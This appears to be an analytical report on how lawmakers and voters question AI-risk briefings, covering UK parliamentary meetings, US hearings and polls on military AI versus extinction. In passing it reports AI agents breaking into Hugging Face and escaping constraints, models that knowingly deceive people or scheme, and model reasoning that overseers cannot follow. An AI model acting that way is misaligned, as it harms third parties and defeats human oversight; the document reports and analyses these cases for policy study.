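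After hearing about the risks, one parliamentarian replied that if a system were too dangerous, "the board will stop it. That is what boards are for!" García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always work perfectly, but someone who thinks boards usually work can concede that they don't without changing his mind. It would be more useful to ask whether the board would find out in time, and whether it would accept the cost of stopping. OpenAI, for example, did not know at first what its agents had done to Hugging Face. As for the cost, WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that the board of the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, 11 days after he resigned in November. Donald Trump, who had lobbied for him, said board members were easy to convince once the share price began to fall. (Huang denies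 that Trump pressured them.) Anthropic's six-week delay, however, shows that companies sometimes do hold back.

When García Martínez explains scheming, some people assume that an AI has to be conscious or evil to deceive anyone. She answers that a system may work out that its developer's intended strategy isn't the one that best serves its own long-term goals, and she recommends saying so before the misunderstanding arises. She is right that deception requires neither consciousness nor malice, since a poker program can bluff without either. But she assumes that the system has long-term goals, which people who see AI as a tool would dispute. They will want evidence of AI pursuing goals, and there is some in Apollo Research's tests. Speakers can also revive the misunderstanding by accident. Liu, summarizing what Apollo Research's head, Marius Hobbhahn, told the Senate, says that models "knowingly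 deceive humans", and a listener could easily take "knowingly" to mean "consciously".

### Objections from people who doubt a remedy

Politicians can accept that AI is dangerous and still see no point in a briefing about it. Some told García Martínez that governments had failed even to remove videos of suicides from the internet, so they could hardly manage something as powerful as advanced AI. They were thinking of social media, but its unexpected harms had convinced other politicians that they needed to plan ahead. García Martínez agrees with the complaint but argues that it is a reason to act now, because nobody can uninvent a technology after its release.

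Her reply explains why governments should act early, but not why they would succeed. She addresses this better elsewhere in her briefing, with cases in which governments made companies prove safety first. Engineers have to show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, drug companies have to run trials, and regulators certify aircraft before they carry passengers. The comparison has a weakness, because engineers know how to test a bridge, while AI developers don't fully understand the systems they build.

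Pessimism about regulation extends beyond Britain. Maxwell Frost, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, told colleagues in April 2026 that he had no faith in Congress to put common-sense rules in place.

The most practical question came from a parliamentarian who interrupted García Martínez halfway through her explanation to ask what a single politician could do. A person could leave the meeting well informed, the parliamentarian said, and "still not know what to do." García Martínez thinks the question was fair and now mentions possible next steps earlier in these conversations.

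This is a sensible change, though its value depends on what the steps are. Signing a statement is easy and achieves little by itself. Supporters have since questioned ministers and spoken in debates. In March 2026, the MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment, which ControlAI had helped to draft, to a cybersecurity bill. According to lgonza, the amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that could seriously harm infrastructure, national security or human life. The House of Commons had not considered it by early May.

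### Two ways to begin

García Martínez advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk." The listener will probably ask "How so?", and an adviser from a campaign group then has to defend an extraordinary claim on her own authority. If she answers with a story about an AI escaping its developers, it will seem abrupt to someone who doesn't know how AI works.

She begins instead by quoting the 2023 statement and showing its list of signatories. She explains who Hinton and Bengio are, points out the company heads, and lets the parliamentarian read. Some remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." If they seem surprised or uncomfortable, she says she felt the same and wondered what was behind the concern. Then she explains how companies develop AI.

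With the second opening, the listener can check the page in front of him to see whether the people named said it. The obvious next question is why they said it, so he asks about Hinton's reasons instead of García Martínez's credentials. The disadvantage is that naming company heads also invites the objection about exaggeration.

This account is plausible, but it is only one speaker's impression. García Martínez doesn't report how often she tried each opening or how many people signed after each. Her preferred opening also includes a printed list and a personal story, and either might matter more than the wording. ControlAI could have tested the openings by choosing one at random before each meeting and recording the first question that followed. Even with 140 briefings, it could detect only a large difference in signatures. If 33 percent signed in one group of 70 and 48 percent in another,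 chance could still explain the gap.

Authority doesn't persuade every lawmaker. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes the senior Democrat on a congressional committee, who said anonymously of Coxon's warning, "I think he's wrong." The same lawmaker said that people who bring extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. As a former industry researcher, Coxon had much of the authority that García Martínez says she lacks. But he had also relayed a prediction that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, whereas the 2023 statement only calls for making extinction risk a priority.

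García Martínez wants politicians to be able to repeat her arguments in their own words, and at least one politician uses this argument. At an event on 29 April, Senator Bernie Sanders pointed to the researchers and company heads who had signed the 2023 statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). He complained that the US Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. He may well have chosen the argument without ControlAI's help.

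Aryeh Englander recommends a third way to begin in *On presenting the case for AI risk* (2022). In talks to engineers, many of whom worked on AI for military, space or public-health uses, he started with the problems of existing systems, such as programs that satisfy the letter of their instructions in unwanted ways. He added only at the end that the same problems could become catastrophic in more powerful systems. He recalls almost no resistance. Listeners often drew the conclusion themselves, and usually rejected the reasons he offered not to worry.

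As far as Englander remembers, he met real resistance only when he began with long-term dangers or spoke to people who already associated the subject with science fiction or a philosophy they disliked. But those conversations were with partly different people, so the order of topics may not explain the resistance. He also points out that his usual audience was easy to persuade. Engineers who build safety-critical systems know that nobody will use an unreliable system, and he was mainly asking them to take more care with present-day AI.

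One reader of his post had also found that most people agreed with the case in this form, but hardly any of them changed what they did. Another argued that early failures are normal in a young field, so a speaker still has to explain why engineers wouldn't fix them before they killed anyone. Listeners may accept the opening simply because it leaves out this disputed part.

### Congressional staff in 2023

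In May and June 2023, Orpheus, a pseudonymous writer then working with the Center for AI Safety, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in Washington. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, reports that the staff were more open than Orpheus had expected. Few had firm views on AI risk, and some, instead of laughing at the idea of extinction, said they were worried about AI like Skynet in the *Terminator* films.

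Orpheus usually introduced the subject as global security risks from advanced AI, described some ideas for regulation and then paused. The staff often asked one of these questions:

- What are the extinction risks?
- What should Congress do about deepfakes?
- How can it regulate AI without stifling innovation?
- How can it regulate AI without losing to China?
- Do you have a draft bill?

They also asked how a large language model differs from other AI and how many companies build the most advanced systems. Staff asked about deepfakes, a problem they already had in mind, even though Orpheus had come to discuss something else, which shows that a speaker's topic doesn't determine what people ask.

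The request for a draft bill resembles the British parliamentarian's question about what to do next. Orpheus later regretted not bringing a draft. Many staff were glad that someone was thinking about extinction but had no plans to work on it themselves. Only about a tenth of offices were considering a leading role in legislation.

The Center for AI Safety published its statement while these meetings were under way. Orpheus then began to mention it, but doesn't say whether the questions changed afterward.

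### One roundtable, many concerns

On 16 April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), a news report that the congressman posted on his website, lists what members raised with the executives and academics who attended.

| Member | Concern or question |
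|---|---|
| James Walkinshaw, Democrat | Federal workers may be giving chatbots sensitive government data |
| William Timmons, Republican | Should it be illegal for AI to use a person's likeness in pornography? |
| John McGuire, Republican | AI could stop US forces from taking lethal action for "moral" reasons |
| Yassamin Ansari, Democrat | The use of AI in the war with Iran, its energy consumption and its effect on the climate |
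| Eric Burlison, Republican | What can congressional districts do to attract AI firms? |
| Eli Crane, Republican | Could the AI race mean that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction"? |

McGuire worried that a machine might refuse to help kill, which is almost the reverse of the usual fear about autonomous weapons. His concern recalls the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the military use of AI.

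Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, told members he didn't think AI was "going to kill us". But he said the government should seriously fund safety research, because people need to know much more about how the models work. He gave Crane an opinion about the danger and also suggested something Congress could do about it, the kind of suggestion the British parliamentarian had found lacking.

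The members all attended the same roundtable, so its title can't explain why one asked about pornography and another about human survival. The report probably favours the most striking remarks, though, and a full transcript might show several members asking about the same thing.

### Questions after the Hugging Face attack

Lawmakers' questions became more technical after the attack. House Democrats asked OpenAI, among other things, whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). In September Hawley sent the company 16 questions (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The same week, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess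 its models (Scripps News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). Letters like these show what an office wants on the record, and the staff may have written most of the questions.

At Hawley's "Rogue AI" hearing on 30 September, senators asked about liability, China and the limits of human oversight. Hawley asked why developers shouldn't simply pay for the damage their systems cause, a question that doesn't depend on whether AI would lead to extinction. He said he was unsure about extinction but deeply concerned about cyberattacks.

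Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, raised the fear that China would keep developing AI if the United States slowed down. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted this and asked why a country that severely restricts the internet would let rogue AI agents run free. Gallego has a point about what China would allow the public to use, but a government can restrict chatbots at home and still develop powerful AI quickly.

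Gallego also asked Hobbhahn how soon AI systems might start communicating in ways that people can't reliably follow. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months," meaning that it had already happened. The year before, researchers had studied an OpenAI model whose reasoning wasn't entirely in English or fully understandable. Gallego's question was much more advanced than asking what a language model is, as congressional staff had in 2023. But the contrast doesn't show how much Congress as a whole has learned, because a senator with prepared staff and expert witnesses is hardly comparable with a junior aide in a private meeting.

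The New York City Council held its own hearing on 5 October. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’ in NYC hearing* (2026) reports that Speaker Julie Menin asked how to weigh the development of advanced AI against competition with China. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, answered that AI with the wrong goals was also an adversary and might one day be more powerful than China. That is a reason to fear winning the race carelessly, but it leaves open what China would do if America slowed down.

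Menin also asked about legal liability for deaths and serious financial harm. She concluded that none of the four companies present could quantify the risk of "something cataclysmic" and called their answers troubling. Without a number, the companies couldn't assure her that the risk was small, but they weren't necessarily hiding anything, because no reliable method exists for calculating one.

Nobody seems to have published the questions from a closed Senate briefing on 16 September that may have been the most relevant meeting of the autumn. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) announced the session for senators of both parties with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Senators might have asked more basic or more sceptical questions there than in public, as British politicians did when García Martínez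 gave them a private setting for "silly questions".

### What seems to shape the questions

Recent news is the influence on lawmakers' questions with the best evidence behind it. The letters to OpenAI cite the attack directly, and Liu calls it the hearing's central example. In April, before the attack, many members at the roundtable had worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had just described as very good at hacking. But news also affects which hearings take place and who testifies, so lawmakers may ask about an incident partly because a colleague has invited them to a hearing on it. News doesn't always lead to questions about catastrophe. In early December 2026, Huang testified to House committee leaders and then to the Senate Banking Committee. Lawmakers pressed him on espionage and on Nvidia chips that had reached China, according to WXXI News and Daily Sabah's *Remarkable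 grilling*. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Sanders told the Senate that week that AI development should count as a national emergency.

A lawmaker's committee assignment probably affects whether she asks about AI at all. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong said it would be "a waste" for staff to learn a lot about AI when a special committee could do that work. But committee assignments can't explain why members of one subcommittee raised such different subjects in April.

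Pressure from voters might matter too. Representative Bill Foster told Politico that AI was consistently one of the top issues for voters, if not the top one. In The Argument's poll three months earlier, only 6 percent of voters had named it among their top two issues. The September news may have raised that share, but Foster hears from voters who choose to talk to him, and he was campaigning for a special committee on AI.

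The parties differ more clearly in what they want done than in what they ask. Solender reports that most of the members who called for urgent action after Coxon's warning were Democrats, and that Republican leaders showed little urgency. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* also describes splits within each party. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned against an emergency session, while Republican Anna Paulina Luna called for a special one. In their questions, members of both parties raised the worry about China in September, and a Republican asked the question about self-destruction in April. García Martínez had expected large differences between British parties but noticed few. Orpheus found no trait that reliably predicted which staff would be sympathetic.

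The evidence on occupation is mostly anecdotal. García Martínez thinks party affects a meeting less than a background in computer science, past work on problems that require cooperation, such as the environment, or a child who works in technology, but she gives no counts. Englander's engineers are consistent with the idea that people apply their professional habits to AI, but he had no comparison group. Crane asked about human survival, although his combat service as a Navy SEAL might have suggested he would ask about weapons.

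García Martínez's view that personal use of AI affects how seriously people take the danger is also only an impression. She thinks people dismiss the danger because they have barely used chatbots and were disappointed by them, and she has noticed that people are often surprised by the result when they ask ChatGPT for a speech in their own style. But the congressional staff whom Orpheus met in 2023 knew very little about AI, and most of them didn't dismiss the danger. Some may never have used a chatbot, and so had no disappointing experience of one.

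## Military use compared with catastrophic risk

In April 2026, Representative McGuire worried that AI could stop US forces from taking lethal action, a concern close to the Pentagon's own complaint about Anthropic. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic had become public in February, and pollsters ran at least five surveys on military AI over the following four weeks. Americans overwhelmingly said that a human should decide whether to kill. It is much harder to tell whether weapons worry people more than extinction does, because hardly any surveys have covered both.

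### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) summarizes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to give the military broader access to its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. By early March, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued.

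On 27 February OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, which it said contained the protections Anthropic had been fighting for. Many people didn't believe it. Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) reports that uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped 295 percent overnight, though without the usual daily number of uninstalls we can't tell how many users left. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's written principles from July rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems".

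The courts have split because the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to doubt that it could rely on Claude in an operation, given the limits Anthropic had built into the model and their unresolved contract dispute, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge argued that openly enforcing restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law was written to address.

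The second designation therefore remains in force despite the California ruling (The National Law Review, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). The Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

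### Five polls in four weeks

Two of the five polls had sponsors with an interest in policy. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, hired the pollster Morning Consult for *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, hired the same pollster for its *National Tracking Poll* (2026).

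| Poll in 2026 | Sample | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF/Morning Consult, 25 February | 1,976 adults | Whether a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force | 79% yes |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation/Morning Consult, 6–8 March | 2,200 adults | Whether AI weapons should ever decide on their own to take a life in war | 29% agree, 57% disagree |
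| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | Whether they side with Anthropic or with Hegseth | 47% Anthropic, 31% Hegseth |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 19–23 March | 1,397 adults | Whether the military should use AI to select targets | 36% support, 51% oppose |
| Fox News, 20–23 March | 1,001 registered voters | Whether a human or AI alone should have the final say on a strike that could kill | 93% human, 7% AI |

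A badly designed question probably explains why 29 percent of respondents appeared willing to let AI weapons kill on their own. The question begins "Do you believe", which calls for a yes or a no, but the answers run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Just before it, the same people had rated a statement that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment, and 75 percent agreed while 11 percent disagreed. Someone in a hurry could easily have ticked "agree" again to mean that humans should decide.

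The two shares add up to 104 percent, so at least 4 percent of the sample agreed with both. Some of them may have a consistent view, for example that commanders should use their judgment in deploying a weapon and then not intervene. But on the next question, 73 percent supported requiring a human operator's approval and about 13 percent opposed it. The 57 percent therefore probably understates opposition to weapons that act without human approval. Rocco (2026) announced the results in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, which reports the 75 percent figure but not the 29 percent. The organisation's president had also signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

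Fox News also asked voters how comfortable they were with the military using autonomous weapons systems, and nearly two-thirds were uncomfortable. Among Republicans, 52 percent were comfortable, yet at least 90 percent wanted a human to make the final decision on a deadly strike, so at least 42 percent of Republicans gave both answers. Either they weren't picturing a weapon that attacks without a human deciding, or they were comfortable with autonomous weapons only if a human would decide. In both cases, they took "autonomous" to mean less independence from human control than the people who negotiate over these weapons do.

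The question about targets in Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey also doesn't mention whether an officer would check the AI's choice before anyone fired. Supporters might imagine software that suggests targets to an analyst, while opponents might imagine a drone that chooses targets itself. In the same poll, 45 percent favoured military surveillance "for security purposes" and 44 percent opposed it.

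Responses to the surveillance questions varied considerably with the wording. When ITIF asked about AI-powered *mass* surveillance, 54 percent called it too dangerous and 30 percent thought it necessary for safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked about continuously tracking the communications and movements of American citizens, and 62 percent opposed allowing it. Quinnipiac's respondents could have been thinking of foreign enemies, so the three results don't contradict each other.

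### Six dangers with nearly the same score

ITIF also had people rate six uses of AI separately. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) gives the question, which was how concerned people were, "if at all", about each potential use. These shares were very concerned:

| Potential use of AI | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
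|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading misinformation or manipulating opinion | 56% | 62% | 54% | 8 |
| Weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement | 54% | 63% | 49% | 14 |
| Tracking people's online activity without their knowledge | 54% | 60% | 52% | 8 |
| Errors in high-stakes military situations with no human to intervene | 54% | 61% | 51% | 10 |
| Mass surveillance of citizens by the government | 53% | 59% | 48% | 11 |
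| Other nations using AI militarily against the US | 53% | 55% | 55% | 0 |

The poll doesn't support ranking misinformation as Americans' top worry and killer robots as their second. Each figure has a margin of error of 2 points, and the last five items differ by a single point, or about 20 of the 1,976 people, so their order isn't meaningful.

Misinformation is slightly harder to judge because it leads the lowest items by 2 to 3 points. The same people rated all six items, so the margin of error for the difference between two items depends on how many people rated them differently, a number the memo doesn't include. The margin would be about 2.4 points if 30 percent did and about 3.1 if 50 percent did. Misinformation's lead may therefore be real, but it is too small to plan a talk around.

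The published shares fit at least two explanations for the similar scores. People may have considered each danger and found them equally worrying, or about half of the sample may be very concerned about AI in general and have given the top answer six times.

The list did not include extinction or a superintelligence that escapes control. The results therefore don't show how many of the 54 percent who were very concerned about autonomous weapons were more worried about extinction. The October list by ABC and Ipsos included extinction but not weapons.

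### Surveys with both dangers on one list

The closest thing to a direct comparison of military use and catastrophic risk is a set of expert ratings in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025, 272 experts rated the expected severity of 24 risks over five years on a scale from 1 to 5, assuming that nobody introduced new safeguards. "Dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics" tied for first at 3.49, followed by "weapons & cyberattacks".

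"Dangerous capabilities" and "Weapons & cyberattacks" are broader categories than loss of control and military use, so the experts' ranking of them did not place loss of control above military use. The first covers AI that can deceive people, design weapons or copy itself, whether the harm comes from a malicious person, a misaligned system or an accident. The second covers every case in which humans use AI as a weapon, from cheap malware to bioweapons and lethal autonomous weapons, and includes criminals as well as armies. According to a footnote, an AI helping to make a bioweapon would plausibly belong in both. None of the five most severe risks was specifically about AI pursuing its own goals.

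The estimates also depend on how catastrophe is defined. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses within five years. A very bad cyberattack might cause losses that large without killing anyone. The same experts would presumably have given extinction a far lower chance.

For the public, the nearest equivalent is a 2023 YouGov poll on nine possible causes of human extinction. Sixty-six percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and 46 percent about AI, which came fifth. The outcome was the same for every cause, which makes the comparison unusually direct, although nuclear weapons are not autonomous weapons. The poll suggests that Americans find nuclear weapons a more believable cause of human extinction than AI.

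Other studies found a similar pattern, though their lists of concerns didn't include autonomous weapons. Harms that people cause with AI ranked above rogue AI in Anthropic's survey and above extinction in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test. When Clearer Thinking asked Americans to rate 16 concerns about AI, the top three were misinformation, scams and the use of AI for authoritarian control. This is decent evidence that misuse worries people more than loss of control, but only indirect evidence about military use, since misuse by terrorists, for example, is different from use by an army.

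Comparing levels of concern across polls supports a similar conclusion, but less certainly. In ITIF's February poll, 54 percent were very concerned about autonomous weapons, while in Quinnipiac's September poll, 38 percent were very concerned about a threat to human survival. The alarming summer came between the two polls, which should have narrowed the gap, if anything. But ITIF interviewed people online and Quinnipiac by telephone, where people may be less inclined to sound alarmed. ITIF also asked about something a manufacturer could build today, while Quinnipiac asked about what future systems "could potentially" do.

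Autonomous weapons alarm a majority of people who read about them in a survey, but few seem to think of them first. Autonomous weapons weren't among the ten largest categories of worry that AI researchers named in the London survey, or among the five main reasons Americans gave Pew for rating AI's risks as high. Loss of control was on both lists. Both surveys predate the dispute with Anthropic, and the answers might be different now.

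### Why party matters more for some questions

Fox found that 52 percent of Republicans and 27 percent of Democrats were comfortable with autonomous weapons, a gap of 25 points. In the autumn polls the parties were only 10 to 16 points apart on extinction. It would be easy to conclude that weapons are a partisan subject and extinction isn't. But the party gap on military AI runs from nothing to 64 points, depending on the question:

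- whether a human should always make the final decision to kill (ITIF): 81 percent of both parties said yes
- very concerned about weapons that fire without human involvement (ITIF): 14 points
- comfortable with the military using autonomous weapons (Fox News): 25 points
- in favour of the military using AI to select targets (Quinnipiac): 36 points
- siding with Anthropic over Hegseth (Change Research): 64 points

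The 14-point gap is the fairest one to compare with the gap on extinction, because both questions asked people to judge how bad a danger was. The two gaps are about the same size. The parties differ more when a question asks people to approve of something the current US military might do. In March 2026, that military answered to a Republican president and was at war with Iran. Under a Democratic president, the gap might shrink or even reverse, but none of these polls can test that.

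Naming a politician seems to push people further towards their party's position. Change Research described Anthropic's position and then Hegseth's, and 78 percent of Democrats but only 14 percent of Republicans sided with Anthropic. ITIF asked whether private AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as autonomous weapons, without naming anyone, and 43 percent of Republicans said yes. The questions differ in other ways, so Hegseth's name may not account for the whole difference. Change Research's summary that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines" is wrong, because Republicans preferred Hegseth by more than four to one.

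Views on military AI also differ by age. Quinnipiac found that 69 percent of the youngest generation opposed using AI to select targets, compared with 32 percent of the oldest. A speaker should therefore expect more objections to military AI at a university than at a retirement home, whatever the talk is about.

### Rivals, troops and other conditions

Before 2026, campaigners could point to polls with large majorities against autonomous weapons. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes two that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned. In 2018, Ipsos found that 61 percent of respondents across 28 countries opposed using such weapons. In 2019, YouGov found that 73 percent of respondents in ten EU countries wanted their governments to work towards a ban. Neither figure shows how people would answer if refusing the weapons had drawbacks.

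Political scientist Michael Horowitz tested Americans' attitudes toward autonomous weapons in two survey experiments in 2016. Support for developing the weapons rose when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. People also became much more willing to use them when doing so would protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that public opposition depends on context, and he warned against strong claims about public opinion on a technology people have barely encountered.

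The 2026 polls fit his conclusion. Only 21 percent of ITIF's respondents wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, and 49 percent wanted research without deployment. ITIF then asked whether the country should research and develop them to understand the technology and defend against enemies, even if it never deployed them, and 71 percent agreed. These answers are consistent, since the first two groups add up to 70 percent, but the same opinions can produce a headline about rejecting AI weapons or one about supporting them.

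YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026), an April survey, is a more extreme case. Of 1,120 Americans, 60 percent agreed and 12 percent disagreed with a statement from the defence software company Palantir that someone will build AI weapons whatever happens, and that "Our adversaries will not pause". Respondents could agree with this prediction and still want a treaty, or regret that it is true. The statement also includes only one side's reasons. Many respondents may have been agreeing with whatever sounded wise, since 60 percent of the same sample also agreed with another Palantir statement, that defeating an opponent is a moment to pause and not to rejoice.

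*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, separates principled opposition to autonomous weapons, the conviction that a machine must never make a life-or-death decision, from opposition that depends on how well the weapons work. It cites newer research by Horowitz and Maxey that found both kinds. The distinction matters for predicting opinion because better accuracy should win over the second group but not the first.

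According to the same study, people who object to lethal autonomy on principle will probably be less supportive of military AI in general, because the phrase "military AI" may bring killer robots to mind even when the subject is something else. Machine-learning researchers seem able to distinguish autonomous weapons from other military uses. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, each researcher considered two of three kinds of work, chosen at random: lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and algorithms that help the military store and transport supplies. They overwhelmingly opposed work on the weapons but objected much less to work on logistics. The survey defined lethal autonomous weapons for them, and a speaker could do the same.

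### People with military experience

The limited evidence doesn't show that people with ties to the military trust military AI much more than other voters do. Fox found that 45 percent of voters who had served were comfortable with autonomous weapons, compared with about four in ten voters overall. The sample of 1,001 voters can't have included many veterans, so this difference may be due to chance. Ninety percent of the veterans wanted a human to make the final decision. Change Research found that 44 percent of voters from military families sided with Anthropic and 35 percent with Hegseth.

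Serving officers, unlike veterans and relatives, would have to use the weapons and answer for the results. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who has surveyed his colleagues, reported in 2024 that officers can approve of AI-enhanced military technologies they don't trust. An officer who expects the enemy to have a weapon may want it too, even if he doubts that it works well. The same reasoning raised support among the civilians in Horowitz's study.

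Technical insiders have been more outspoken. The Atlantic Council reports that almost 40 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a court brief in Anthropic's case warning that today's AI systems are too immature for use in lethal autonomous weapons. The brief doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

### Why a talk about catastrophe might prompt questions about weapons

A speaker who warns of human extinction may get questions about drones and killer robots. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Something in the talk or the news probably prompts these questions, since so few people mention weapons when pollsters ask an open-ended question about what worries them about AI. There are four plausible explanations.

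People may find it easier to imagine harm with a familiar human behind it. Quinnipiac's September question supports this, since more people feared humans using AI than feared autonomous agents. People can fear a general who orders a strike without a theory of machine goals, because they understand his motive. This would explain questions about surveillance or a hostile country's use of AI. It is less convincing for autonomous weapons, because most people object that no human makes the decision. Fear of a weapon without an operator is already closer to a fear of losing control.

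Wars in the news may also raise concern about military AI. Fox interviewed voters as the conflict with Iran entered its fifth week, and Representative Ansari asked about AI in that war three weeks later. Gates had suspected a similar effect during the invasion of Ukraine. But no pollster had asked Fox's question in the same words beforehand, so the war's effect on the answers is unknown. It could even have reduced concern, since Horowitz's experiment suggests that people become more willing to use such weapons when troops are in danger.

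The influence of films is the most popular explanation and the hardest to test. In a 2018 study, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have frightened them, but people who already distrust armed machines may also be drawn to such films. Films also don't clearly steer an audience towards military use. In the *Terminator* series, Skynet is a military system that turns on its makers and starts a nuclear war, so the story is about both a weapon and a loss of control. A listener who mentions the Terminator may well have understood the speaker and be using the only example they know.

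The last possible explanation is that the policy was already in dispute. "Should the Pentagon be allowed to use Claude in autonomous weapons?" has two named sides and calls for a decision, while superintelligence is a less definite topic. This explanation fails for the general public in February, because 56 percent of ITIF's respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute and only 12 percent had heard a lot. Lawmakers and people who go to talks about AI are much more likely to have followed it. McGuire's worry in April is what one would expect if they had.

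These explanations predict different timing. If films were the main cause, questions about weapons should have been about as common in 2024 as in 2026. If the main cause was the dispute or the war, the questions should have jumped in the spring of 2026. Speakers who kept dated notes of their audiences' questions could check this, though they would have to allow for changes in their own talks. For lawmakers, the dispute seems the most likely cause, because it is about something they can vote on. For other audiences, the evidence doesn't favour any of the four explanations.

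### How military AI could lead to catastrophe

A question about AI weapons can also be a question about catastrophic risk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three core risks: loss of control, misuse, and war, meaning a catastrophically harmful conflict between great powers over AI. Military AI might contribute to a disaster on that scale in at least three ways.

The most direct link between military use and catastrophic risk is nuclear command. To take invented numbers, suppose an AI system interprets ten ambiguous signals a year for a nuclear power and wrongly reports an attack once in every thousand signals. Over 20 years it interprets 200 signals, and the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. Whether a false report led to war would depend on whether the people who received it had the time and confidence to doubt it. An AI could create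 this risk without goals of its own or unusual intelligence if it had a place in the chain of command and people had learned to trust it.

Escalation is a second route. If two countries' automated defences face each other, a mistaken shot by one may trigger a response from the other before any officer understands what happened. Nobody would have chosen this result, but it is hard to classify as loss of control in the strict sense because each system could be doing exactly what its designers intended.

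Arms races connect military use more closely to loss of control. In the expert survey, "competitive dynamics" meant a race in which companies or states develop and deploy AI quickly to gain an advantage, making them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. A government that fears falling behind has a reason to cut testing short, whether it is building a drone or a superintelligence. A young independent surveyed by Change Research made the connection unprompted, writing that the race for general AI "feels like a nuclear arms race". The public's response to rivals in Horowitz's experiments, and perhaps in the Palantir item, suggests that voters may not resist such a race once it has begun.

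### What merging the two can hide

The argument for treating military use and catastrophic risk separately is that they need different remedies. About three-quarters of Americans support requiring an operator to approve every strike, but that rule would not stop an AI from escaping a company's test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any weapon or soldier involved, so the company's later promise never to direct autonomous weapons would not have prevented the accident. The halt to superintelligence that Soares wants would not affect existing drones.

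*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers loss of control the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. Many AI researchers would dispute that, but even if they are right, it is a mistake to merge military use with catastrophic risk, because an audience that leaves a talk believing the danger is killer robots will think a weapons treaty solves it.

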